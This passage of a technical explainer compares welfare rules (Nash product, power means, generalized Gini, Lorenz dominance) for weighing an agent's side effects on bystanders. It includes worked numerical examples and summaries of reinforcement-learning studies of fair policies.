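If the designer multiplies each bystander i's values by a positive constant aᵢ, every plan's product is multiplied by the same factor, a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ, so the ranking of plans stays the same.

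The property also keeps C from gaining by falsely multiplying every reported value by ten. Any bystander can still gain by overstating their disagreement point. Suppose D reports a disagreement point of 6 while the others stay at zero. Plan 3 then scores 5,488, Plan 1 scores 4,800 and Plan 4 scores 3,600, while Plan 2 leaves D below the reported point. The agent switches from Plan 4 to Plan 3, and D gets 8 instead of 7.

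### Why the product fails for losses

A designer might try to multiply losses instead and minimize the result. In the running example, this produces the following scores:

| | Losses of A, B, C, D | Product of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 0, 0, 14, 0 | **0** |
| Plan 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 256 |
| Plan 3 | 6, 6, 6, 0 | **0** |
| Plan 4 | 5, 5, 4, 1 | 100 |

Plans 1 and 3 tie for best because at least one person loses nothing in each, which makes the product zero. As long as D loses nothing, the agent could take everything from A, B and C, and the product would still be zero. The rule also favors unequal losses when everyone loses something. If two people lose 5 each, the product is 25, but if one loses 9 and the other 1, it is 9.

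Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, explains the failure more generally. Cousins defines *malfare* as a measure of overall harm and considers formulas called *power means*, which raise each loss to a power p, average the results and take the pth root. A fair measure should never increase when losses become more equal and their total stays the same, and this requires p to be at least 1. The product corresponds to p = 0, so it can increase when losses become more equal.

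At p = 1, malfare is the average loss, and as p grows it approaches the largest loss. With p = 2, Plans 1 to 4 score 7.0, 4.0, 5.2 and 4.1, so Plan 2 is slightly better than Plan 4. A designer who wants some aversion to inequality can use this kind of power mean, but it requires everyone's losses to be on a common scale.

Economists who study how to divide chores look for critical points of the product of losses among the efficient divisions, rather than minimizing or maximizing it (*Competitive division of a mixed manna*, 2017). *Algorithms for Competitive Division of Chores* (2019) gives an example with two such points, one a local maximum among the efficient divisions and the other neither a maximum nor a minimum. Critical points can identify fair ways to share chores, but they don't give an agent a score to maximize or minimize.

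### How the disagreement point changes the choice

The product of levels avoids these problems only if the designer can choose a suitable disagreement point. The table uses the same disagreement point for all four bystanders.

| Disagreement point | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Plan 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | **15,915,200** | 15,524,784 | 15,204,352 | 15,894,450 |
| 0 | 19,200 | 16,384 | 21,952 | **25,200** |
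| 6 | 0 | excluded | **1,024** | 810 |

With the point set at 6, Plan 1 scores zero because C's value is exactly 6. The designer has to exclude Plan 2 because D's value is below 6, which would make D's factor negative.

The disagreement point also controls how much priority the worse-off receive. If it is far below everyone's level, a gain of 5 points increases each person's distance above it by a similar percentage, so the product behaves like the sum. If it is just below someone's level, a small gain for that person is a large percentage increase, so the product behaves more like maximin. In this example, Plan 4 wins at every common disagreement point from about −45 to 5. A reviewer should ask for such a range because it shows whether the choice of plan depends on the exact disagreement point, which nobody can justify precisely.

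### Four candidates for the point

*Zero future reward* is the easiest choice, since the designer can use the value functions as they are. However, this point depends on how someone wrote the rewards. If D's value function includes an arbitrary constant of 100, D's levels under the four plans become 108, 104, 108 and 107, so D's losses are small in percentage terms. The agent then switches from Plan 4 to Plan 2, the worst plan for D.

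A *subsistence floor* is the lowest level that anyone should have to accept, such as being able to prepare one hot meal. It has a moral meaning, and excluding plans that leave anyone below it guarantees everyone that minimum. The designer can define the floor separately on each person's own scale, which preserves scale invariance. But if the floor is 9, D starts below it and no plan raises D above it, so the rule cannot rank any of the four plans.

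Using each person's *worst feasible outcome* as their zero point is close to Kaneko and Nakamura's origin. If the worst outcome is the flood in Plan 6, the zero points for A, B, C and D are 0, 0, 5 and 3, and Plan 4 beats Plan 3 by 9,900 to 8,820. Like a scale from zero to one, these zero points depend on which plans the designer includes. With only the original four plans, they are 14, 14, 6 and 4. Plans 1, 2 and 3 then all score zero because each is the worst plan for somebody, and Plan 4 wins with a product of 30.

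An example from Moulin shows how the choice between two reasonable zeros can change the outcome. People who live along a street of length 1 must agree where to put a shared facility that each of them wants nearby. Everyone's zero could be set at a distance of 1, or each person's zero could be set at the greatest distance the facility could be from their own home. Suppose there are two people, one at the left end of the street and one in the middle. The product is highest when the facility is halfway between them if the first zero is used, and when it is right outside the middle person's home if the second is used.

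The *unharmed baseline* is what bystanders have if the robot leaves them alone. An agent that maximized the product of bystanders' changes from this baseline would be rewarded for doing more harm, because negative factors can multiply to a positive number. Plan 2 has the highest product, 256, and doubling everyone's losses would raise it to 4,096. This baseline seems closest to Nash's original idea, but Nash considers only situations in which both people could gain, and side effects offer bystanders nothing to gain.

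### Zeros and negative values

With a disagreement point of zero, bystander E's fixed level of 0 makes every plan's product zero, so the agent can flood the kitchen without penalty, as under maximin. If E's level were 0.01 under every plan, the rule could penalize the flood, because E's factor would scale every product equally and the ranking would depend only on the other bystanders' levels.

A bystander near zero can also dominate the product. If D were at 0.03 instead of 8, gaining a tenth of a point would more than quadruple D's level. That would outweigh A, B and C each falling from 14 to 9, so the Nash product would approve the same kind of exchange that maximin does.

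Negative values make the product meaningless. In a gridworld where each step has a reward of −1, two bystanders who need 5 and 6 steps have values of −5 and −6, whose product is 30. If the robot doubles the number of steps each needs, the product rises to 120. With three bystanders, the product is negative.

There are several repairs, and each has a cost.

The designer can shift everyone's value by adding a constant K, such as the maximum number of steps in an episode. This sets the disagreement point at −K. Suppose one plan makes two bystanders take 4 and 16 steps, and another makes each take 11. With K = 20, the second plan has the higher product, 81 to 64. With K = 100, the first does, 8,064 to 7,921. If K is the maximum episode length, whether one bystander has to take 16 steps therefore depends on a technical setting.

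The designer can add a small positive constant λ to each person's value and maximize the sum of ln(vᵢ + λ). This prevents a level of zero from making the score infinitely bad, but λ then determines how heavily the score penalizes leaving someone with nothing. If two people can have either 100 and 0 or 1 each, the agent chooses the first option when λ is above about 0.01. The choice also depends on units. Multiplying the (vᵢ + λ) terms ranks the options the same way as summing their logs, and at λ = 1 the products are 101 for the first option and 4 for the second, so the agent chooses the first. If the designer records the same values in hundredths of a point and keeps λ at 1, the products are 10,001 and 10,201, so the agent chooses the second.

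The designer can bound the logarithm by treating every level below some small number ε as equal to ε. The score is then always finite, but the agent has no reason to protect anyone already below ε. The result also depends on the units in which the designer states ε.

*Counting zeros first.* Researchers in fair division sometimes choose the outcomes that leave the fewest people at zero and then multiply the remaining people's levels. This preserves scale invariance and solves the problem with E. However, raising one person from 0 to 0.001 takes priority over any loss to the others that leaves them above zero. The method also cannot handle negative values and, like leximin, produces only a ranking.

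### Welfare Q-learning

When an agent affects people at every step, it also has to consider what each person has already received. Fan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that buys dessert for a household whose members have different tastes. The fair choice this week depends on who got their favorite last week. An ordinary policy depends only on the current state, which may not contain this information.

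Standard *Q-learning* stores a number Q(s, a) for each state and action, which estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. Fan and colleagues' method, *Welfare Q-learning*, stores a list of numbers instead, one for each person. It also keeps a running record of the discounted rewards each person has received. With W as the Nash product or another welfare function, each step works as follows:

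1. For each action, add the record to the discounted list of expected future rewards, and calculate W for the totals.
2. Take the action with the highest W, or occasionally a random one in order to explore.
3. Observe everyone's rewards r and the new state s′.
4. Find the action a* in s′ whose list has the highest W, this time ignoring the record.
5. Move Q(s, a) part of the way toward r + γ · Q(s′, a*).
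6. Add the new rewards, suitably discounted, to the record.

Suppose two people have received 10 and 2 so far. One action would give them a further 4 and 1, and another would give them 1 and 3. Their totals would be 14 and 3 after the first action and 11 and 5 after the second. An agent that multiplies the totals chooses the second action, because 11 × 5 = 55 is more than 14 × 3 = 42. If it ignored what they had already received, it would choose the first, because 4 × 1 = 4 is more than 1 × 3 = 3.

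Fan and colleagues show that this record can matter a great deal. In their example, one of n people, chosen at random, receives 1. The agent then picks an action that gives 1 to everyone except one person. If it remembers who received the first reward, it leaves out that person and everyone ends with 1. Without a record, it guesses correctly with probability 1/n, and every wrong guess leaves someone with zero. The expected Nash welfare is 1 with the record and 1/n without it.

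They also present a proof that the table of estimates converges, but it relies on a false lemma, which says that each update brings any two tables closer together. The lemma fails when two actions are almost tied. Suppose the rewards for two actions are (1, 4.01) and (4, 1) in one table, and (1, 3.99) and (4, 1) in another. The tables differ by only 0.02, but the first action has the larger product in one table and the smaller product in the other. The update therefore uses (1, 4.01) in one case and (4, 1) in the other, which differ by about 3. The method may still converge in practice, but this proof doesn't guarantee it.

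### Why the best policy is hard to find

Fan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can always get arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare, unless P = NP. This holds even without any randomness in the environment. The proof converts a known hard problem, dividing indivisible items among people, into a reinforcement learning problem:

1. Arrange the items in a sequence and create one state for each.
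2. In each state, let the agent choose who receives the item. That person's reward is the value they place on it, and everyone else's is zero.
3. Each deterministic policy now corresponds to one way of dividing the items and has the same Nash welfare.

An efficient method for finding nearly optimal policies would therefore also find nearly optimal divisions. Euiwoong Lee proved in 2017 that finding such divisions is NP-hard beyond a certain degree of accuracy. A robot that decides item by item who gets the last of the shared groceries faces the same problem. The difficulty disappears if the designer multiplies people's expected rewards instead of averaging the product over episodes.

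### The taxi and the treasure

Fan and colleagues tested their method in two gridworlds. In the first, a taxi could carry one passenger at a time between several pairs of origins and destinations. Each pair counted as a separate person, who received a reward of 30 for a correct delivery. Picking up or dropping off a passenger in the wrong place reduced everyone's reward by 10. In the second, an agent collected gold, gems and swords on a 5 × 5 grid where the resources appeared and disappeared at random. Each type of resource stood for a person, and each item was worth 10.

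There were three comparison methods:

- *Linear weights*: a weighted sum of everyone's rewards, with the weights that gave the highest Nash welfare.
- *No record*: the table learned by Welfare Q-learning, but with actions chosen from the current state alone.
- *Taking turns*: a policy that served one person for a fixed number of steps and then switched to the next. In the taxi world, the best interval was 227 steps.

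Fan and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs and recorded scores every 10,000 steps. Welfare Q-learning achieved the highest Nash welfare in both worlds. In the taxi world, linear weights produced the highest total but the lowest Nash welfare, because no set of weights led the taxi to serve everyone. Taking turns did almost as well as Welfare Q-learning in the taxi world, but it did worse in the resource-collection world because the agent passed by nearby items that belonged to someone else.

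These comparisons are fairly demanding, because Fan and colleagues searched for the best weights and the best interval. But learning slowed as they added people, and the method needs a table with a separate entry for every combination of state, action and person. The people in these worlds are also the ones the agent serves, so the experiments don't test how the Nash product works as a penalty alongside another task.

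A further test by Fan and colleagues demonstrated the scale invariance of Nash welfare. When all items were worth 10, the agent with linear weights neglected swords. When the value of a sword was raised to 50, it collected swords and ignored gems. The agent trained on Nash welfare collected a similar mixture in both cases. Because of the problem with zeros, Fan and colleagues maximized the sum of ln(Rᵢ + λ) instead of Nash welfare itself, where Rᵢ is person i's accumulated reward, and they considered only policies under which nobody's total was negative.

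### Methods from 2025 and 2026

An agent that learns by trial and error may harm bystanders while it is still learning. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training on a fixed set of recorded behavior. The method adjusts a weight for each person during training. For the Nash product, the correct weight is one divided by that person's total reward, so an extra point counts twice as much for someone with half the total. Another term discourages behavior too far from the recordings, where the agent's estimates would be unreliable.

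They tested this in a maze of four rooms with three goals, each rewarding a different person. The data consisted of 300 runs by an agent that moved at random. In the table, Jain's index measures equality, from 1/3 if one person receives everything to 1 if all three receive the same amount.

| | Random agent | Trained on the sum | Trained on the Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total return | 0.024 | 0.086 | 0.082 |
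| Jain's index | 0.710 | 0.500 | 0.996 |

Training on the Nash product achieved almost perfect equality and reduced the total by only about 5%. The reduction was small because the goals in this maze were similar, so it could be much larger elsewhere.

*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to welfare calculated separately for each episode. The state includes a running record of what each person has received, and the reward for each step is the resulting change in welfare. If two people have received 10 and 2, giving the second person another point earns ln(3/2), about 0.41, while giving it to the first earns ln(11/10), about 0.10. These step rewards add up to the welfare of the whole episode, so an ordinary learning algorithm can maximize them. But the logarithm is still undefined until everyone has received something.

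A designer who is unsure about the Nash product can compare it with other rules before choosing a policy. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, develop algorithms that find a small set of policies containing a nearly optimal one for each rule in a family. The family includes the sum, the Nash product and maximin. People could then discuss a few concrete policies instead of an abstract formula.

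Researchers have also applied Nash bargaining to language models trained on human preferences. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, lists it among the methods that stop one group from dominating the others, but notes that results depend strongly on the chosen welfare function. (*Nash learning from human feedback* is a different idea. As *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) explains, it looks for a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies.)

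*S2T-RLHF* (2026), another method for preference training, defines the disagreement point as what each party receives if they reach no agreement. For groups of users, the designer could set this point to each group's score for the model before training. Nash's theory fits this case better than the bystander case because training can improve the model for every group, whereas a robot's side effects usually leave bystanders with only losses to share.

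## Weighting the worse-off more without ignoring the rest

The generalized Gini rule, part of a family of rules that the economist John Weymark set out in 1981, also favors people at low levels. Each person's weight depends on their rank, whereas in the Nash product it depends on how low their level is. The largest weight goes to the lowest level and the smallest to the highest. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, Plan 4 scores 0.4 × 7 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.1 × 16 = 11.9. The designer can also apply the weights to losses, with the largest weight on the largest loss, in which case the lowest score is best.

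| | Levels, lowest first | Score on levels | Losses, largest first | Score on losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 6, 8, 20, 20 | 10.8 | 14, 0, 0, 0 | 5.6 |
| Plan 2 | 4, 16, 16, 16 | 11.2 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | **4.0** |
| Plan 3 | 8, 14, 14, 14 | 11.6 | 6, 6, 6, 0 | 5.4 |
| Plan 4 | 7, 15, 15, 16 | **11.9** | 5, 5, 4, 1 | 4.4 |

When the weights apply to losses, A and B get the two largest weights under Plan 4 because they lose 5 each, although both still have 15. D ends up with the least but gets the smallest weight.

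Applied to levels, the rule avoids two problems of maximin. Plan 7, which gives D a tiny gain at the others' expense, scores 8.64, well below Plan 3. Bystander E, whose level is always 0, gets the largest of the five weights and adds nothing to the score, but the other four bystanders still count, so the robot still has a reason not to flood the kitchen.

### Why the weights must be positive and decreasing

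The rule satisfies anonymity because sorting removes the names. It satisfies the Pareto principle because raising one person's level raises at least one number in the sorted list and lowers none, and every weight is positive. It also satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle. If one point moves from the third-lowest person to the lowest without changing the order, the score gains 0.4 and loses 0.2, for a net rise of 0.2. A larger transfer that changes the ranking can be split into small ones that each raise the score.

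Besides the sum and maximin, the family has leximin as a limiting case, which the rule approaches as each weight becomes much larger than the next. If all levels are whole numbers from 0 to 20, weights that shrink by a factor of 21 at each rank reproduce leximin's ranking exactly and give the designer a score to add to the agent's reward.

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, use an equivalent definition, which takes the lowest weighted sum across all possible ways of assigning the four weights to the four people. For Plan 1, the sum is lowest when C gets 0.4, D gets 0.3, and A and B get the two remaining weights.

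Alamdari and colleagues suggest applying the rule to considerate agents by giving larger caring coefficients to people with lower expected returns. The coefficients then have to change with the outcome. If the designer instead sets them once, from the baseline, with 0.4 for D and 0.2 each for A, B and C, the rule becomes an ordinary weighted sum. It selects Plan 1 over Plan 4, by 12.4 to 12.0, because C's coefficient stays at 0.2 even when C falls to 6.

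### Power means

The power means that Cousins uses to measure harm can also combine levels:

M = ((v₁^p + … + vₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

For levels, where more is better, p must be at most 1, and a lower p gives more priority to people at low levels. At p = 1, the formula gives the average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which ranks plans as the Nash product does. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest level. All levels must be positive, and as with the Nash product, the result depends on where the designer puts zero.

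| p | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Plan 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sum) | **13.50** | 13.00 | 12.50 | 13.25 |
| 0.5 | 12.64 | 12.25 | 12.34 | **12.95** |
| 0 (Nash product) | 11.77 | 11.31 | 12.17 | **12.60** |
| −1 | 10.21 | 9.14 | 11.79 | **11.81** |
| −2 | 9.09 | 7.34 | **11.37** | 10.98 |
| −∞ (maximin) | 6.00 | 4.00 | **8.00** | 7.00 |

Plan 1 scores highest when p is above about 0.77, Plan 4 when p is between about −1.05 and 0.77, and Plan 3 when p is lower still. A list of these three plans therefore contains the best one for every p. The algorithms of Kim, Moondra and colleagues search for such lists and shorten them by accepting policies that are nearly best. Here, Plan 4 alone achieves at least 87.5% of the highest score at every p, so a designer who finds that close enough doesn't need to choose a p.

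### When an unaffected person changes the answer

Power means are *separable*. They transform each person's level separately and add up the results, apart from a final step that doesn't affect the ranking. Anyone whose level is the same under two plans therefore doesn't affect the choice between them. The sum, the Nash product and Heitzig and Potham's exponential rule are also separable, but the generalized Gini rule isn't.

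Suppose the robot could raise D from 7 to 9 by lowering A from 15 to 11, with no effect on B or C. If B and C are both at 10, A is the best off and has a weight of 0.1. The change adds 0.4 × 2 and subtracts 0.1 × 4, so the score rises by 0.4. If B and C are both at 20, A is second from the bottom and has a weight of 0.3, so the score falls by 0.4. Whether the rule favors the change therefore depends on how well off B and C are, even though the change doesn't affect them.

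Some egalitarians would accept this, because they think the strength of A's complaint depends on how A compares with others. For a designer, it is mostly a nuisance, because the robot needs data on the levels of people it doesn't affect, and someone has to decide which people to include.

Separable rules have a different weakness in that a large enough group can outweigh any one person. The table shows, for each rule, how many people must be in the same position as A and B before Plan 1, which puts the whole loss on C, ranks above Plan 4.

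| Rule | People needed |
|---|---|
| Sum | 2 |
| Nash product | 3 |
| Generalized Gini, weights in equal steps (…, 3, 2, 1) | 4 |
| Power mean, p = −1 | 6 |
| Power mean, p = −2 | 10 |
| Generalized Gini, each weight half the one before | Never |

With halving weights, the worst-off person has slightly more weight than everyone else combined, so a one-point gain for that person outweighs a one-point loss for all the others together, however many there are. Weights that fall in equal steps protect the worst-off person much less, because that person never has more than twice the average weight.

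### A separable rule tested on side effects

*Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) tested several separable rules in gridworlds that other researchers had built to study side effects. In two gridworlds, the agent delivered bottles and could drop some on the way. Dropped bottles broke in one, but the agent could pick them up in the other. In the third, the agent had to push a box aside without trapping it in a corner, and in the fourth, it could take a shortcut through doors that it was supposed to close. The agent received one reward for its task and another for avoiding side effects, so the rules combined two objectives rather than the interests of several people.

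The most successful rule transformed each value x and then added up the results:

- f(x) = ln(x + 1), if x is above 0;
- f(x) = 1 − e^(−x), otherwise.

The new rule gives gains less weight as they grow and losses more. The threshold method it was compared with counted the task only once a minimum level of safety was met. All the methods eventually learned the tasks about equally well, so they differed in how they performed while learning. The new rule averaged 5.57 with breakable bottles, against 2.55 for the threshold method. In the other three worlds, the two were within about a point of each other.

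Smith and colleagues also changed the scale of the rewards. Multiplying the task reward by 100 had little effect on the new rule. Dividing the side-effect reward by 100 lowered the new rule's score in the box world from 11.06 to −15.22, and the threshold method failed there in the same way.

The exponential makes the rule very sensitive to units. Smith and colleagues designed it for values mostly between −3 and 3. At −3, f is about −19, but at −50, the penalty for a dropped bottle, it is about −5 × 10²¹, which no realistic gain could offset. When the four bystanders' losses are measured in points, the rule selects Plan 2, as minimax loss does. It selects Plan 4 when one unit is ten points, and Plan 1 when one unit is a hundred points.

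### Training on the generalized Gini rule

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer adapted three standard learning algorithms to the generalized Gini rule. The first, DQN, normally estimates one value for each action. Their version estimates a separate value for each user and picks the action with the highest Gini score. The other two, A2C and PPO, adjust the policy directly. Their adapted versions compute the adjustment that would help each user and combine these, giving the largest weight to the user with the lowest expected return. The weights halved from each user to the next better-off one.

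They compared the adapted and original algorithms in three simulations:

- *Conservation*: a task like the one in Park and colleagues' tests, with sea otters and the abalone they eat each counting as a user.
- *Traffic*: a junction of four roads, also like the one in Park and colleagues' tests, with each road counting as a user.
- *Data center*: the agent divided network capacity among 16 computers, with a penalty for long queues.

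In all three simulations, every adapted algorithm had a higher Gini score than its original and smaller differences between users. In the conservation task, the scarcer species also did better. But the adapted algorithms led to a lower total density of animals, longer average waits at the junction and less total capacity in the data center. Siddique and colleagues call the loss at the junction limited. They averaged over 50 runs in the first two simulations and 20 in the third, so the direction of these results is fairly reliable.

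The same formula favors the worst-off more heavily in the data-center test than in the conservation test because the data-center test has more users. In the conservation test, the weights were two to one. In the data-center test, the weights halve from each of the 16 users to the next better-off one, so the eight best-off users together have about 0.4% of the weight. The rule is then close to maximin for most purposes.

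### What fairness cost in a crop-growing world

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) measures the loss from weighting the worse-off more. In one of its experiments, an agent harvested apples, melons, berries and wheat, which regrew at different rates and had different values. Each crop counted as a user. The experiment compared training on the sum with training on the generalized Gini rule, using the same three algorithms for both.

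It also tested a third approach, which leaves a finished agent unchanged and corrects its choices during use. A small additional network learns from recordings of the agent to predict how much each action would raise the Gini score, given what each user has received so far. The system then makes actions with high predicted gains more likely. A setting controls the strength of the correction, from none to completely overriding the original agent.

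The table gives the total reward followed by the reward from the lowest crop, averaged over five training runs.

| Algorithm | Trained on the sum | Trained on the Gini rule | Trained on the sum, corrected during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700, 0.01 | 483, 52.12 | 804, 0.03 |
| A2C | 600, 0.01 | 614, 0.00 | 695, 0.02 |
| DQN | 530, 0.09 | 619, 0.05 | 639, 0.22 |

With PPO, the Gini rule lowered the total by 31% and raised the lowest crop from almost nothing to 52. With the other two algorithms, the same rule did not raise the lowest crop. A fair objective does not guarantee that training will find a fair policy, so a designer has to check each person's level after training.

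The correction raised the total for all three algorithms but left the lowest crop near zero. The paper describes these policies as both fair and efficient, but the evidence from this world mainly supports efficiency. The correction worked better in the conservation task, where the corrected agents had smaller differences between species and a higher minimum than any others, including agents trained on the Gini rule.

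This approach could let a designer make an existing agent more considerate of bystanders without retraining it. But the system must observe each user's reward during use, and a robot rarely has a running measure of how much each bystander is losing.

### Choosing the weights after training

A designer who doesn't know which weights to use can train an agent for all of them. In their June 2026 work on Pareto-optimal policies, Siddique and colleagues train one network that takes the weights as an input. The user can then choose the weights and get a matching policy.

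They developed three versions. The basic version chooses actions by their Gini scores. The second adds a record of what each user has already received, and the third also chooses actions partly at random. They compared these with three existing methods on three tasks: the conservation task, a grid where the agent collected gold, gems and stones, and an online shop that chose which of seven products to advertise.

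Their methods had the highest Gini scores in all three settings. They measured the range of trade-offs by *hypervolume*, the volume of possible outcomes that at least one policy in the set matches or beats. The third version's hypervolume was 39% larger than the best existing method's in the collecting task, but only 3% larger in conservation and 1% larger in advertising, where results varied far more than that between runs. The basic version had a slightly smaller hypervolume than the method it was built on, so fairness alone did not widen the range of trade-offs. The methods work only when the agent has a limited list of actions.

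Siddique and colleagues also argue that there is always a policy that is best under both the Gini rule and some set of fixed weights. This holds only if the agent may choose at random. In Park and colleagues' example, two people can get 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or 1 each. With Gini weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the third action scores 1 and the others score 0.6. But no fixed weights rank the third action first, because at least one of the others always has a weighted sum of 1.5 or more. Choosing between the first two actions with equal probability scores 1.5 under the Gini rule, more than any single action does.

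### Plans that no weights would select

*Lorenz dominance* lets a designer discard some plans without choosing weights. The designer sorts each plan's levels from lowest to highest and computes running totals. Plan 4's levels of 7, 15, 15 and 16 give totals of 7, 22, 37 and 53.

| | Lowest | Lowest two | Lowest three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 6 | 14 | 34 | 54 |
| Plan 2 | 4 | 20 | 36 | 52 |
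| Plan 3 | 8 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Plan 4 | 7 | 22 | 37 | 53 |

One plan dominates another if none of its running totals is lower and at least one is higher. Of the four plans, only Plan 4 dominates another, and it dominates only Plan 2. The three tests of a rule had already ranked this pair but no others.

A plan's Gini score can be written as a weighted sum of its running totals. Each total's weight is the corresponding Gini weight minus the next one, except that the last total keeps the last Gini weight. With Gini weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, each total has a weight of 0.1, so Plan 4 scores 0.1 × (7 + 22 + 37 + 53) = 11.9. Decreasing Gini weights make every total's weight positive, so a dominated plan loses under every generalized Gini rule. The designer can safely drop Plan 2 and discuss the other three with the people affected.

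Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues built a learning method on this idea in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (2026). Their agent planned new public transport lines in Xi'an and Amsterdam. They divided each city into two to ten groups by house prices, and each group's reward was the share of its travel demand that the line met. A comparable method that kept every policy satisfying the Pareto principle found fewer than ten policies when there were up to three groups, but more than sixty when there were ten groups. The standard Lorenz method found fewer than ten policies for every number of groups. In Xi'an, it also scored higher for every number of groups they tested on a measure that multiplies the total reward by a factor for equality.

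A short list is easier to discuss, but it can still contain very unequal plans. In an example from Michailidis and colleagues, two groups get 8 and 0 under one policy and 3 and 4 under another. The running totals are 0 and 8 for the first and 3 and 7 for the second, so neither dominates. A plan with a higher total than all the others always stays on the list, which is why Plan 1 survives here.

They also offer an adjustable version for people who want a longer list. It compares plans by a mixture of the sorted levels and the running totals, where λ is the share given to the sorted levels. At λ = 0, this is ordinary Lorenz dominance. At λ = 1, a plan drops out only if another is at least as good at every rank and better at one. Plan 2 returns to the list once λ exceeds 0.5.

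### Asking how much loss is acceptable

To choose weights, a designer can ask people how much a better-off person may lose to spare the worst-off person one point. Suppose they answer 4 points for the best-off of four bystanders, 2 for the next and 4/3 for the one after that. Dividing 1 by each answer gives relative weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, compared with 1 for the worst-off. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights from worst-off to best-off are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

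Under a power mean, if the better-off person's level is k times the worse-off person's, the acceptable loss to the better-off person is k^(1−p) points for each point spared the worse-off person, as long as the changes are small. At twice the level, an acceptable loss of 2 points gives p = 0, 4 points gives p = −1, and 8 points gives p = −2. A second question can test whether the formula fits. Someone who answers 3 at twice the level should answer 9 at four times the level, and if they answer 4 instead, no power mean represents their view.

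Questions about actual plans may be easier to answer. Moving from Plan 4 to Plan 3 gives D 1 point and takes 1 each from A and B and 2 from C. Moving to Plan 1 instead gives A and B 5 each and D 1, and takes 10 from C. Someone who rejects both moves has a p between about −1.05 and 0.77. If they use Gini weights that shrink by a constant factor instead, each weight should be between 50% and 93% of the one before. Every value in these ranges selects Plan 4, so the designer doesn't need a more precise answer for this choice.

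Weights for four people don't determine the weights for a hundred, so the designer should also consider larger groups. With weights of 100, 99, 98 and so on down to 1, a point for the worst-off person outweighs a point from each of the 13 best-off, but not from each of the 14 best-off. With halving weights, it outweighs a point from each of the other 99. Halving weights therefore keep many people's small losses from outweighing the worst-off person's, but they give the best-off person almost no protection, since they would let that person lose more than 10²⁹ points to spare the worst-off person one.

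## Training an agent on a rule that is not a sum

A cleaning robot that works in the same building every day can harm the same people again and again. The designer then has to choose when to combine their losses as well as how. There are three places to apply a rule W:

- *In the final state*: apply W once, to bystanders' value functions when the agent finishes.
- *Step by step*: apply W to the losses at each step and add up the results.
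- *On totals*: add up each person's losses over a whole episode, meaning one complete run of the task, and then apply W.

Without discounting, applying the sum rule at each step and adding the results gives the same answer as applying it to each bystander's total loss, because the order of addition doesn't matter. With other rules, the two methods can give different answers.

The considerate reward of Alamdari and colleagues uses the final state, which suits bystanders who wait until the agent has finished. This is also the easiest option for training, because any rule that produces a number gives each final state a fixed score. A standard algorithm can treat that score as an ordinary reward.

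### The incentive never to finish

An agent can avoid a penalty that falls at the end by never reaching the end. Suppose each step costs the agent 1 and γ is below 1. Working forever costs it 1/(1 − γ) in total. If it finishes after T steps instead, its total reward is higher by:

γᵀ · (α₂F + 1/(1 − γ))

The agent therefore finishes only if α₂F is above −1/(1 − γ), no matter how quickly it could finish. With γ = 0.99, the threshold is −100. If α₂ is 1 and four bystanders each have a value of −30, the sum is −120, so an agent trained on the sum never finishes. An agent trained on maximin does finish, because the minimum is −30.

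Proposition 1 of Alamdari and colleagues rules this out for an average F if γ = 1, the agent's own reward is negative at every step and some policy is certain to finish. Every optimal policy then finishes with probability 1. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose an optimal policy might never finish. From some state, its probability of finishing is then below 1.
2. An endless run costs at least some fixed amount per step, so its total is minus infinity. The policy's expected reward from that state is therefore minus infinity too.
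3. A policy that is certain to finish has a finite expected reward, because it takes a finite number of steps on average and F adds a finite amount.
4. The policy that might never finish is therefore not optimal.

The proof also requires α₁ > 0, a condition missing from the proposition. If α₁ = 0, extra steps aren't penalized, so an agent facing a negative F does best by working forever.

The proof requires only that F be finite. The lowest of several finite values is finite, so the result also holds for the minimum, and it holds for the plain Nash product too. It can fail for the logarithm of the product, which is minus infinity whenever someone ends at their disagreement point. If every way of finishing carries some risk of that, finishing and never finishing both score minus infinity, and the agent has no reason to finish. The result does hold for the logarithm if the agent can always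 finish with everyone above their disagreement point, or if the designer puts a lower limit on the logarithm.

With discounting, the designer can set a time limit and apply F to the state the agent has reached by then. Stalling still shrinks the penalty but no longer removes it.

### Two days of blocked paths

Bystanders who are present while the agent works suffer losses along the way. Suppose that on each of two days the cleaning robot has to block either one person's path, A's or B's, which causes that person a loss of 1, or half of each path, which causes A and B a loss of 0.6 each. The table shows the minimax loss scores of three plans, where lower is better.

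| Plan | Losses on day 1 (A, B) | Losses on day 2 (A, B) | Score step by step | Score on totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always block A | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Alternate | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | **1** |
| Half of each path | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = **1.2** | 1.2 |

If the rule scores each day separately, always blocking A scores the same as alternating between the two people, because one person loses 1 each day and the score doesn't depend on which one. Alternating scores better if the rule is applied to each person's total loss, because neither person loses more than 1.

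Applying the rule to each day separately can even select a plan that is worse for everyone. The half-blocking plan has the best score day by day, but A and B each lose 1.2 under it, compared with only 1 each under the alternating plan.

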